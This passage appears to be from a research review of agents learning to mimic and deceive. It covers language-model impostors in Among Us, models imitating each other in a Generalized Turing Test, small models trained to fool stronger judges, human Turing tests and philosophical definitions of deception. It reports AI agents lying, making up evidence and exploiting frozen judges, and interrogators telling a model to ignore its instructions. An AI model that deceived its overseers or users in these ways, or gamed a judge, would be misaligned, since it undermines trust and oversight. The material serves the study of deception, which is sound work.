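Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on a text version with four crewmates and one impostor. Each player speaks twice per discussion, using at most about a sentence each time.

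A reward for winning did not teach the crew to talk usefully, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. Crewmates practised naming the impostor from what they had seen and heard. A crewmate that spoke also earned a reward equal to the rise in the total probability that living crewmates assigned to the true impostor. If three crewmates gave the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 after it, the speaker would earn 0.5. Impostors received the same reward with its sign reversed, so they gained directly by moving the crew's beliefs away from the truth.

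Crews run by the untrained model won fewer than 20% of games on the standard map. Crews given the full training won twice as often as crews trained only with rewards for winning. Crews and impostors then took turns training against each other's earlier versions, and the crews' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

The impostors learned to accuse somebody else and to talk like crewmates. In one published game, an impostor named Pink said Orange was the likely culprit, and the others voted Orange out. In another, the impostor told its accusers to shut up, and it lost the game. Untrained impostors also imitated the crew to some extent, probably because language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. The crewmates were often dishonest too, making up evidence against the actual impostor.

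An accident during development may be more relevant to the mimic game than any of these figures. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes stopped speaking in discussions. Only the impostor still talked, so the crew voted out whoever spoke and at first won nearly every game. In effect, the crew had found a separating signal, but the impostor could copy it just by keeping quiet. Sarkar and colleagues regarded it as a failure for that reason and prevented it by keeping one crewmate fixed, so they didn't find out how long it would have worked against an impostor that was also learning.

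In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) gave copies of the language model Llama 3.2 a role and the rules, without further training. They ran 1,100 games with four to eight players and up to three impostors. The impostors won more often than the crew, especially when there were several of them.

Nearly everything either side said was an attempt to direct the others, such as proposing to check a certain room. Impostors offered slightly more explanations and denials. When they deceived, they mostly equivocated, making vague or hedged statements that they could later deny having meant, and rarely told outright falsehoods. Impostors became more deceptive under suspicion, but neither this nor the amount of talk was reliably linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger attribute the vagueness to training that rewards both factual accuracy and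 completing a task, not to deliberate manipulation.

Other models may well be better at talking their way out of suspicion. In a 2023 study by O'Gara of a similar game called Hoodwinked, stronger models deceived more successfully mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion, not because they acted differently. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which cites this study, moves the game into a three-dimensional world where players can mislead through movement as well as words.

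### How the designs differ

The experiments with a hidden or disloyal agent differ from each other in ways that affect what they can say about red.

| Experiment | Who learns | Meaning of messages at the start | What else can expose the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leni and colleagues | everyone | none | nothing |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | the newcomer, then the team | fixed by the team's earlier training | movement, though nobody is looking for it |
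| Aitchison and colleagues | everyone | no messages | movement and shooting |
| Brandizzi and colleagues | villagers only | none | votes |
| Sarkar and colleagues | both sides in turn | English | movement and killings |
| Milkowski and Weninger | nobody | English | movement and killings |

The most lopsided results come from games in which one side could not adapt. The newcomer tripled its return against a fixed team, and villagers won 98% of games against werewolves that followed fixed rules. When both sides learned in *Among Us*, the result was close to even. The *Among Us* result is the more useful comparison for red and blue, because they learn at the same time.

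Imitation is much easier for agents that already have a language. A language model can pick up the crew's way of talking within a single discussion, whereas red has to learn from rewards which strings pass for blue's. The impostors' mimicry is therefore weak evidence that reward alone would teach mimicry to agents without a language. The mimic game is still the only direct evidence for that.

Players in *Among Us* can check what others say against what they have seen them do. A crewmate who saw the killing can't be persuaded that it didn't happen, and Sarkar and colleagues chose the game partly because claims in Mafia have no such evidence behind them. Denials in *Among Us* therefore aren't quite cheap talk, and its impostors have a harder job than red.

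Hiding also conflicts with winning when an agent's actions can reveal its role. The red soldier can look blue by helping to drag the general to safety, but then it loses the game, and shooting him reveals that it is red. This may be why it did not learn to deceive without a bonus. In the mimic game, by contrast, red loses nothing by writing ABB.

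## Language models that imitate and question each other

In the Generalized Turing Test of Mitropolsky and colleagues, only the conversation can expose an impostor, unlike in *Among Us*, where a killing can also do so. A coin flip decides whether the interrogator, B, questions a fresh copy of itself (in blue's role) or A, an agent instructed to imitate B (in red's role). When B has asked enough questions, it answers 1 to accept the other party as a copy or 0 to reject it.

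The test measures B's distinguishing advantage, d(A, B). Because both cases are equally likely, this equals

d(A, B) = ½ × (share of its copies that B accepts − share of A's imitations that B accepts)

If B accepts 90% of its copies and 30% of the imitations, it is right in 90% of the games with a copy and 70% of the games with an imitation. Its average accuracy is 80%, so its advantage is 0.3. A passes the test against B, at a tolerance ε, if B's advantage is at most ε. A can pass because it imitates B well or because B is bad at recognising its own copies.

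If A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A may still fail to pass for C, because A has fooled only B, and C may ask questions that B never asks. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that A will also pass for C under fairly demanding conditions. One of them is that B, as interrogator, sometimes tells the other party to imitate C and then questions it just as C would. They don't claim that current language models meet these conditions. In their experiments, at a tolerance of zero, A also passed for C in slightly under 60% of the cases where A passed for B and B passed for C.

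### Specimens and passwords

A good imitator may fail because it has never met B. In a second version of the test, A can therefore question a copy of B, called the specimen, before the interrogation starts. A can't question the specimen during the interrogation, because it could then forward every question to the specimen and send back the replies.

Access to a specimen shouldn't hurt an imitator that can ignore it. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that an imitator A that passes without a specimen also passes with one, as long as questioning the specimen doesn't make its imitation worse. However, an A that passes with a specimen may fail without one, for example if it needs a password that it can learn only by questioning the specimen.

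Suppose all copies of B store the same password, so that a copy always answers correctly when B, as interrogator, asks for it. An imitator that has met a specimen has already asked for the password, so it can repeat it and be perfectly indistinguishable from B. An imitator without a specimen has to guess. If it guesses correctly with probability *g*, B's advantage is ½(1 − *g*). With a four-digit password the advantage is 0.49995, and longer passwords bring it arbitrarily close to ½.

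The password separates blue from red only because red doesn't know which string to write. Red could write it as easily as blue if it did. The mimicry argument assumes that red can find out which strings earn a blue label, and the password breaks that assumption. In the mimic game, a password would work for only one round, because red would then read it in the record.

A specimen defeats the password only because B gives it to anyone who asks. If the copies shared a secret key instead, the interrogator could send a random number and ask for the encrypted version. The specimen could show A how to encrypt numbers A had already chosen, but not the next one. Mitropolsky and colleagues list more sophisticated password attacks among their open questions.

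In a third version, an outside agent interrogates and has to tell B from an A imitating B. This is closer to the mimic game, where the interrogator is neither red nor blue, but the outside agent must already know how B behaves.

### Nine models question one another

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran the test on nine language models that were current in late April 2026. Developers have since released newer models, which these scores don't cover. In the main experiment's 2,160 trials, each model interrogated every model, including itself, 25 or 40 times. Interrogators could ask up to 40 questions but never went beyond 10 rounds.

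A model's fooling score is the rate at which the other eight models accept its imitations of them. Its distinguishing score is its accuracy, as interrogator, in telling copies of itself from imitators, averaged over the other eight models as imitators. Copies and imitators are equally likely.

| Model | Fooling score | Fooling score after meeting a specimen | Distinguishing score |
|---|---|---|---|
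| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.568 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.712 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.785 | 0.810 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.578 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.425 | 0.513 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.188 | 0.510 |

The average of the fooling and distinguishing scores ranks the models in roughly the same order as public leaderboards based on direct tests of ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues call this remarkable because their test has no set questions, but they don't conclude that the test measures general intelligence.

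GPT-5.4 was the best imitator and one of the weaker interrogators. The acceptance rates for a few pairs show why.

| Interrogator | Accepts its own copies | Imitator | Accepts the imitator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | Gemini | 5% | 0.06 |
| Ministral | 100% | Qwen | 92% | 0.04 |
| Opus | 98% | Gemini | 45% | 0.26 |
| Opus | 98% | GPT-5.4 | 100% | −0.01 |
| Gemini | 95% | Opus | 43% | 0.26 |

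GPT-5.4 caught nearly every imitator, but it also rejected 32 of 39 copies of itself. Ministral made the opposite mistake and accepted nearly everyone. Both have an advantage close to zero, so by the formal definition Gemini very nearly passes against GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 unmasked it in 36 of 38 games. This near-pass reflects GPT-5.4's frequent failure to recognise its own copies rather than successful mimicry by Gemini.

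This severity also inflates GPT-5.4's fooling score, because GPT-5.4 was the only model that didn't have to face GPT-5.4 as an interrogator. Without that interrogator, Gemini and Opus would each have a fooling score of about 0.82, which would remove close to half of GPT-5.4's lead over them. Even so, Opus accepted GPT-5.4's imitation in all 40 games, which no other model achieved.

Some copies may also have failed to convince the interrogator because of their instructions. The published instructions for the party under questioning are the same in every game, so a copy of B was apparently also told to imitate its own model type and convince the interrogator. This gives the copy the same goal as blue, but could also make it overact.

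More turns helped capable interrogators considerably. When Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the number of turns, Opus caught Gemini's imitation 40% of the time with one turn and 90% with three or more. Gemini caught Opus's imitation 20% of the time with one turn and 70% to 80% with three to five. Ministral accepted Gemini's imitation almost every time, however many turns it had. We don't know how much of the gain comes from following up on answers, because extra answers would help even an interrogator that read out a fixed list of questions, and nobody ran a replay test like the one in Sheffield.

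In the main experiment, Opus caught Gemini in only 55% of games, even though it could ask as many questions as it liked. The rate was higher in the fixed-turn experiments, where Opus had to use every turn before giving a verdict. In the main experiment, it may have stopped asking too early. The fixed-turn experiments also used smaller samples, so some of the difference could be chance.

### How a specimen can hurt

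Questioning a specimen helped some imitations a lot and hurt others. In the experiments with a fixed number of questions to the specimen, Gemini always succeeded at imitating Opus when it asked at least one. But Gemini got worse at imitating Mistral Large, and Ministral got worse at imitating Qwen. Most pairs played only 10 games in this version, so the results for single pairs are unreliable, but Ministral's average over all eight targets also fell by half.

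Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from pairs in which the imitator did worse with the specimen than without it. The imitator had often reduced the specimen's style to a checklist, a slogan or a caricature, which was easier to detect than an imitation based on general knowledge.

An imitator can fail in this way even if it uses only phrases that the original uses, as the formula for the best accuracy shows. Suppose B makes a certain kind of joke in 10% of its replies, and the imitator, having seen one in the specimen's answers, makes it in 60%. The total variation distance is then 0.5, and an interrogator that takes the joke as a sign of imitation will be right 75% of the time. One conversation shows what B can write but gives little evidence of how often B writes it. Red has the advantage here in the mimic game because its record covers many rounds.

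### What the interrogators asked

Mitropolsky and colleagues used a set of rules to classify the interrogators' questions. Of 3,105 trials with and without specimens, 2,817 contained an exchange. In 88.5% of these, the interrogator probed style or identity at least once, for example by asking which company had made the other party or watching how it formatted a list. In 62.6%, it used at least one substantive probe, such as a problem in logic, science or programming. Only 7.2% contained substantive probes alone. The 288 trials without an exchange apparently ended with a verdict in the interrogator's first message, before the other party had written anything. The scores include these guesses.

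To see how much depended on style, the researchers told some interrogators to ignore it. They also banned questions about identity and required at least one substantive question. In another version, they told the interrogator to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check. The effect was largest when Opus was the interrogator.

| Games with Opus as interrogator | Free choice of probes | Style and identity banned | Banned, with hard questions |
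|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises its own copy | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Catches Gemini | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Catches Qwen | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Catches Ministral | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Opus's ability to catch Gemini evidently rested on style. This fits the analysis of signals that red can't send. A hard problem separates two models only if one of them can't solve it, and Gemini could solve most of the problems Opus could set. Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, failed whatever the rules were. Harder questions recovered part of the loss against Qwen, whose ability lies between Gemini's and Ministral's.

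The ban may also have worked by leading interrogators to answer "same" by default when they were barred from using their best evidence. Opus did accept nearly everything from Gemini, but the pattern was not general. Gemini caught Opus 36% of the time, down from 58%, and still recognised 24 of 25 copies of itself.

Style is also an unreliable guide because an imitator can talk about it. In one published game, Opus asked whether its partner was exaggerating its Claude-like manner because of the test. Gemini, playing the imitator, admitted that it was, and Opus found the admission so characteristic of a Claude model that it answered "same". In another game, Opus was the imitator, but it dropped the pretence under questioning and wrote a haiku about the Claude behind the mask. An imitator rewarded for hiding its identity would presumably learn not to reveal itself.

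### Learning to be mistaken for a better model

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes an experiment from October 2026 in which the imitator learns from playing, which none of the nine models did. The imitator is a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is both the interrogator and the target of the imitation. Training rewards Qwen when DeepSeek mistakes Qwen's answers for its own.

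Each game uses one problem from an existing collection. The small model answers it, and DeepSeek reads the problem and the answer and estimates the probability *p* that it wrote the answer itself. The reward is the logarithm of *p*.

The small model writes four answers to each problem, and training compares them with one another. If DeepSeek gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.22, −0.92, −1.61 and −2.30. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, with a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. In a short pilot, this reward raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, compared with 7.3 points for a reward that used only DeepSeek's yes or no.

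The researchers froze DeepSeek so it couldn't adapt to the small model's tricks. DeepSeek supplied no example answers, and training did not use the correct solutions. They ran the experiment three times for each of four kinds of problem: multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (KodCode) and database queries (Spider). Each run went through 1,000 training problems twice, and the researchers measured accuracy on a separate set.

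| Problems | DeepSeek's rate of claiming its own answers | Its rate of claiming the small model's, at the start and end | Small model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 17.6% → 22.3% | 57.9% → 70.3% |
| GSM8K | 43.1% | 39.3% → 46.0% | 55.7% → 68.8% |
| KodCode | 63.0% | 41.6% → 50.5% | 38.8% → 44.3% |
| Spider | 96.3% | 66.0% → 78.0% | 47.9% → 59.8% |

(The claim rates for the small model on GSM8K and KodCode come from one of the three runs, and DeepSeek's rates for itself from a check of 100 answers before training.)

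The fooling rates rose only moderately, but accuracy rose in all twelve runs, by an average of 5.4 to 13.0 points depending on the problems. DeepSeek was not especially good at recognizing its own answers. It failed to recognize about two thirds of them on CommonsenseQA, and on GSM8K it eventually attributed the small model's answers to itself slightly more often than it had its own. The small model could therefore pass for DeepSeek in this test even though it was much weaker in mathematics, with 68.8% correct against DeepSeek's 96.3%.

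The rates for different problems also can't be compared with each other, because for Spider the researchers asked DeepSeek whether it would plausibly have written the answer. That is easier to say yes to than whether it actually wrote the answer.

### Why imitation taught competence

A correct answer is good evidence of a strong author. Before training, DeepSeek solved 96.3% of the GSM8K problems and the small model 55.7%. By Bayes' rule, with even odds beforehand, a correct answer comes from DeepSeek with probability

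0.963 / (0.963 + 0.557) = 0.63

and a wrong one with probability 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.443) = 0.08. An interrogator that looked at nothing but correctness would therefore reward correct answers, even though nobody had asked it to grade them. In the mimic game, where no string is better than any other, red can only learn blue's habits. Here the target's most recognisable habit is being right.

DeepSeek's verdicts largely followed correctness. When the small model gave both right and wrong answers to the same problem, the right ones earned more on average in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the kind of problem.

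To test for cause, the researchers took 100 correct answers of each kind and made each one wrong with the smallest possible change, such as altering the final number in a calculation or changing a plus sign in a program to a minus. Separately, they added a line that labelled the text as a candidate response. Making the answer wrong cut DeepSeek's probability of claiming it by a factor of about 3.5 on CommonsenseQA and 70 on Spider, while the added line changed it by a factor of about 2.

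This is decent evidence that correctness matters. The evidence that style doesn't matter is weaker, because one extra line is a poor test of style. In the mathematics and multiple-choice problems, the altered answer contradicted the reasoning above it, so DeepSeek may have rejected it for the contradiction rather than the error.

The imitation reward also gave some credit for near misses. In groups of four programs that all failed their tests, the program that passed more of the individual checks received the higher reward in 62% of comparisons. A reward for correct solutions alone gives all four programs zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Between 74% and 93% of groups got four equal scores under that reward, compared with at most 1.1% under imitation. This may be why imitation did slightly better than training on verified correctness on two of the four kinds of problem (70.3% against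 69.0% on CommonsenseQA, and 59.8% against 59.0% on Spider), although both gaps are well within the variation between runs.

Some of what the small model learned only made its wrong answers more convincing. On Spider, DeepSeek's estimate of the probability that it had written those wrong answers itself rose from 0.36–0.40 on the first pass through the problems to 0.47–0.49 on the second, while its estimate for correct answers stayed near 0.95.

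In a second experiment, the researchers replaced DeepSeek with GPT-5 Mini. Because GPT-5 Mini doesn't reveal its probabilities, they asked it ten times whether it had written each answer. Accuracy rose by 6.9 to 15.6 points on three kinds of problem, with a single run of each, but fell by 22.7 points on GSM8K. There, GPT-5 Mini already identified 85% of the small model's answers as its own at the start, so the small model had little to gain by improving. The small model also gradually began writing its final answers in a format that the grading program couldn't read, which the interrogator's task did nothing to discourage. Some of those answers may have been correct.

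### Imitating a particular person

When a model imitates a person chatting, there may be no correct answer for it to converge on. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write what a given user might have written next, in conversations with chatbots and on Reddit. A much larger model read the user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one an imitation, and rated which was the person's on a scale from 1 (surely the real one) to 7 (surely the imitation).

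If *s* is the rating, the reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A rating of 4 means the judge can't tell, and it earns 0.5. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a reply that looks much more human than a real person's is probably exploiting the judge, as had happened in their early trials. A red agent that maximised the interrogator's belief in blue would have no such cap.

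Next, 360 people tried to pick the real user's reply from each pair. On the chatbot conversations, they picked the imitation 57% of the time when the model was trained with the Turing reward, compared with 49% for a model trained only on examples and 50% for one rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. On Reddit, the figures were 50%, 41% and 52%. The Turing reward therefore clearly beat content matching only on the chatbot conversations. People also found the Reddit replies harder to judge.

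The result on chats resembles the one with robots in Sheffield, where minimising the average error produced a robot that drove unlike any genuine one. A person could reply in many ways, but a model trained to match the one recorded reply gets no credit for a different reply that is equally in character.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same skill is useful for fraud, and they recommend watermarks and better detectors. They also warn that a frozen judge may have blind spots that the imitator learns to exploit. Such blind spots can't fully explain their result on chats, because the imitator also fooled people.

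### Human interrogators

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, repeated their experiment with 15-minute conversations instead of five-minute ones. GPT-5, again instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang, passed for the human in 59% of games, and LLaMa-3.1-405B did so in 56%. Interrogators could still spot ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, which won only 17% of its games. Although the longer conversations had nearly three times as many messages, they didn't make interrogators reliable the way extra turns did for Opus.

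In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations contained small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators wrote something bizarre or tried to override the program's instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore them. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these probes improved accuracy or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. Verdicts were also more accurate when interrogators took ignorance as a sign of humanity, but a knowledgeable model can fake ignorance, just as a red agent allowed longer answers can write short ones.

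Jones and Bergen explain that when a program wins well over half the games, it matches people's expectations of humans better than some humans do. They suggest giving interrogators practice with feedback, which the interrogator in the mimic game gets after every round.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue that it is premature to claim language models have passed the test. When they followed Turing's own instructions more strictly, only one of their participants misidentified the language model. But results depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the five-minute games when it was not given a persona, so a low score for one setup doesn't contradict a high score for another.

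The personal version of the game, which Wellyanto and colleagues published in November 2026, is harder for the imitator because the interrogator knows the target. Among groups of friends, interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built an imitation of one of themselves from ten years of his messages. His friends chose the imitation over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose him over the imitation in 13 of 20. None of these results differs reliably from chance.

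The program often gave itself away by overdoing the author's style. It used his emojis too often, repeated a greeting three times in the same format, and used a favourite phrase early in a conversation when he would have saved it for the end. The imitators that had seen an example made the same mistake.

To keep the game interesting, Wellyanto and colleagues had to ban questions about shared memories, such as last year's birthday present, because a correct answer would give away the real author. One friend recognised him anyway when he mentioned a trip they had taken together. The program was given the same conversation but did not pick up on the reference. The close result therefore depends partly on rules that protect the impersonator, and friends would probably do much better if they could ask anything.

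### A target that stays still

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* leaves training the imitator and interrogator against each other to future work, and suggests starting by letting the interrogator choose the next problem. Research on copying language models has already done part of this under other names.

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to write like GPT-5-Chat while a judge model learned to tell the two apart. When they froze the judge, the small model exploited a weakness in it after about 300 training steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far from GPT-5-Chat's style. When the judge kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. DeepSeek held up better as a frozen interrogator, possibly because it is a large general model rather than a small one trained for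 a single task.

*DIAL* (2025) applies similar training to whole conversations, with a judge that estimates after each message whether the user is real. Each new judge trains only on the latest version of the simulated user. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead describes mixing in older samples so that the judge can still detect earlier tricks, a modern form of the hall of fame from evolutionary computing. *GLARE* (2026) alternates between training a judge to rank a real reply above several generated ones and training the model on the judge's scores. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains the judge and model together on reference answers, without a program to check whether the model's own answers are correct.

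In all five, the imitator and the judge learn, while the target is a fixed set of recorded answers. The judges only read and cannot question the model. In the Generalized Turing Test, the judges do ask questions, but no model learns. No published experiment appears to have trained three language models together as imitator, target and interrogator, so the 2018 networks with at most 16 hidden units remain the only case in which blue, red and the interrogator all adapt.

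The practical aims of this research explain the gap. Someone who wants a cheap copy of GPT-5-Chat has no use for a version that changes its answers to avoid being copied. The model's owner might want that version, but the owner can also refuse access, which blue can't do.

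## Whether concealing a type counts as deception

Red seems to deceive the interrogator when it copies blue's answers, although "deceive" usually suggests a liar who knows the truth, and training gives red only a score for each string. Philosophers of biology face a similar problem, since fireflies and orchids mislead other animals without planning to. These philosophers disagree about what makes such a signal deceptive, and their accounts differ on whether red's answers qualify.

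### A test that needs no mind

*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2019) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a theory that would also cover creatures with little or no mental life, such as bacteria. In a 2008 draft of his book *Signals* (published in 2010), he measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the possible states of the world.

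In the finished book, Skyrms says that a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. It is deceptive if it does this systematically and the misinformation benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Fallis and Lewis explain that Skyrms measures benefit and harm against what each side would have received if the receiver had known the truth.

In the mimic game, there are two possible states: either blue wrote the answer or red did. Suppose again that blue writes *x* 90% of the time and red 60%. After an *x*, the interrogator's belief in "blue" should be

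0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

The interrogator's belief in "blue" was 0.5 beforehand, so it moves away from the truth when red writes *x*. If the interrogator then labels the answer blue, red gains a point and the interrogator misses one. Red's *x* therefore meets Skyrms's definition of deception. Red's *y* does not, because it lowers the belief in "blue" to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, which is closer to the truth.

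Blue also misinforms the interrogator whenever it writes *y*. But this costs blue a point, so it isn't deception.

Particular answers from red can mislead the interrogator, but taken together red's answers are still informative. When red is writing, the interrogator's average belief in "blue" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, slightly closer to the truth than the 0.5 it started with. With even odds beforehand, this average can never exceed 0.5 if the interrogator knows how often each sender uses each string, so red cannot mislead such an interrogator on average. A string that blue uses with frequency *b* and red with frequency *r* contributes rb/(b + r) to the average, which is at most (b + r)/4, and these upper limits add up to 0.5.

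### What happens when the copy is complete

If red also writes *x* 90% of the time, the interrogator's belief in "blue" is 0.5 after either string. The answers don't inform the interrogator, but they don't mislead it either. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe the simplest case, in which a sender uses the same sign in every state and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

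Copying *x* helped red only because *x* was evidence that an agent was blue, and it stopped being evidence once red used it as often as blue did.

This argument assumes that the interrogator's beliefs stay accurate when red changes its behavior. Suppose blue always writes ABB, while red writes AB for 100 rounds and then switches to ABB. The interrogator estimates each sender's habits from the disclosed record, using either every past round or only the last 100.

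| Rounds of copying in the record | Belief in "blue" after ABB, using all rounds | Using the last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Red's first copy completely misleads the interrogator, and later copies mislead it less and less. How long the deception lasts depends on how quickly the interrogator discards old evidence. For the deception to fade, the interrogator must also see the true labels and be able to tell the strings apart. If red keeps changing its habits faster than the interrogator learns them, the deception can continue indefinitely.

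### Objections to Skyrms's test

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* fireflies and eat the males that respond. Skyrms regards this as deception. Fallis and Lewis agree that the mimicry was deceptive when it began, but think it is no longer deceptive once the males' responses have adjusted to it. The flash then correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby, without changing how likely one is relative to the other.

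Fallis and Lewis give the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though one of them is also empty. By Skyrms's definition you have been misinformed, because a false possibility now seems more likely, although you have only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but the usual measures agree that turning over the empty cup makes your probabilities more accurate.

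With only two types, the definitions agree about red. They would disagree if a faulty program sometimes sent the interrogator random noise. Suppose noise, blue and red are equally likely sources, both senders always write ABB, and the noise never contains ABB. Receiving ABB then raises the probability of blue from 1/3 to 1/2. On Skyrms's definition, red would be deceiving the interrogator, even though its behavior hasn't changed. That seems wrong, so Fallis and Lewis's definition is better here.

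Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, makes a related objection to a game that Skyrms used to show that every signal in a stable system could be deceptive. Fallis and Lewis retell the game as a story about animals choosing where to mate. The first number in each cell is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

| Female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
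| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The land-dwelling and amphibious females send the same signal, and the male takes them to the beach. When a female of one type sends it, the probability that she is the other type rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so Skyrms counts the signal as deceptive. Godfrey-Smith replies that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". The females have truthfully conveyed that they belong to one of two types and have withheld which.

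Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, constructs an arrangement for the same game halfway between the two sides' best outcomes. One of its signals lowers the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30 and benefits the sender, so the signal counts as deceptive under Skyrms's test even though the arrangement is a fair compromise. Red can't appeal to such a compromise, because the label on its answer gives one point to either red or the interrogator.

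### Gain, accident and overuse

Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In one of their examples, a sender earns 4 from a misleading signal and would earn 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but it could earn 12 from a signal that misleads nobody. The sender may therefore have sent the misleading signal by accident, and nothing would keep that signal in use. Fallis and Lewis require a benefit that explains why the sender keeps misleading the receiver.

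Red meets this condition as long as the interrogator labels *x* blue and *y* red. Red earns a point for sending *x* and nothing for sending *y*, so training makes *x* more common. The arrangement isn't an equilibrium, but Fallis and Lewis also accept deception outside equilibrium. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose, because people tell white lies for the listener's benefit, but this change doesn't affect red's case.

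Godfrey-Smith's own proposal is that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common. Other uses help to maintain the signal. Fallis and Lewis make this precise by counting the use of a signal in a given state as deceptive if the receiver would do better to respond differently were the sender to use the signal more often in that state. If red wrote *x* more than 90% of the time, the interrogator would do better to label it red, so red's *x* is deceptive on this account too.

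The verdict stays the same when red copies blue exactly. With both at 90%, an interrogator that still labels *x* blue would have reason to stop if red used it any more. Perfect copying is therefore no excuse on Godfrey-Smith's account, although it is on the two accounts that look at changes in belief. (If both senders wrote nothing but *x*, red couldn't use it more often, and the test would have nothing to compare.)

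Fallis and Lewis argue that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. The mimic game supports their claim that it is not sufficient. If blue wrote *y* more than 40% of the time, the interrogator would do better to label *y* blue, so blue's occasional *y* would count as deceptive even though blue loses a point by writing it. Godfrey-Smith could reply that his examples are exploitative uses, in which the sender gains. Requiring the sender to gain would rule out blue's *y*.

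### Whether ABB can be false

The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether mimicry stops being deceptive once its victims account for the chance of meeting a mimic. That would be strange for ordinary lies, since a seller's claim that a watch is a Rolex doesn't become true because buyers expect fakes.

In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) separate what a signal means from the information it carries. They take its meaning from situations where the sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" means wolf because people use it to warn each other, however often a bored boy shouts it. Likewise, the *Photinus* flash means that a receptive female of that genus is present, so a *Photuris* imitation is false even after the males have adjusted to it. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis revised their earlier verdict and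 offered an account of meaning on which mimicry does deceive.

Skyrms and Barrett's proposal does not seem to cover red, and they accept that it is no help where its conditions don't hold. For red's use of ABB to be false, ABB would have to mean "blue wrote this" in the part of the game where interests agree, which is the part between blue and the interrogator. But if red were absent, every answer would come from blue, and ABB would tell the interrogator nothing that AB did not. That part of the game therefore gives ABB no meaning of its own. *Photinus* females, by contrast, flash only when they are ready to mate, so their flash would be informative even if there were no mimics.

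### What red would need in order to intend it

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps intent in the definition of deception but infers it from behaviour. An agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the agent does not believe it. The test for intent is whether the agent would be willing to act differently if the outcome it wanted were guaranteed anyway.

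In the paper's example, an agent that may be strong or weak wants to deter an attack. A weak agent that pretends to be strong would be content to retreat honestly if it knew that no attack was coming, so its intention is to prevent the attack.

Red passes the same test if the interrogator labels ABB blue and AB red. If the verdict were fixed at "blue", red would score a point with either string and have no reason to prefer ABB. Its critic would learn to value all strings equally, and training would stop favouring ABB, the copied string. But if the interrogator already labels everything blue, red's choice of string doesn't cause the verdict, so red has no intent under the test.

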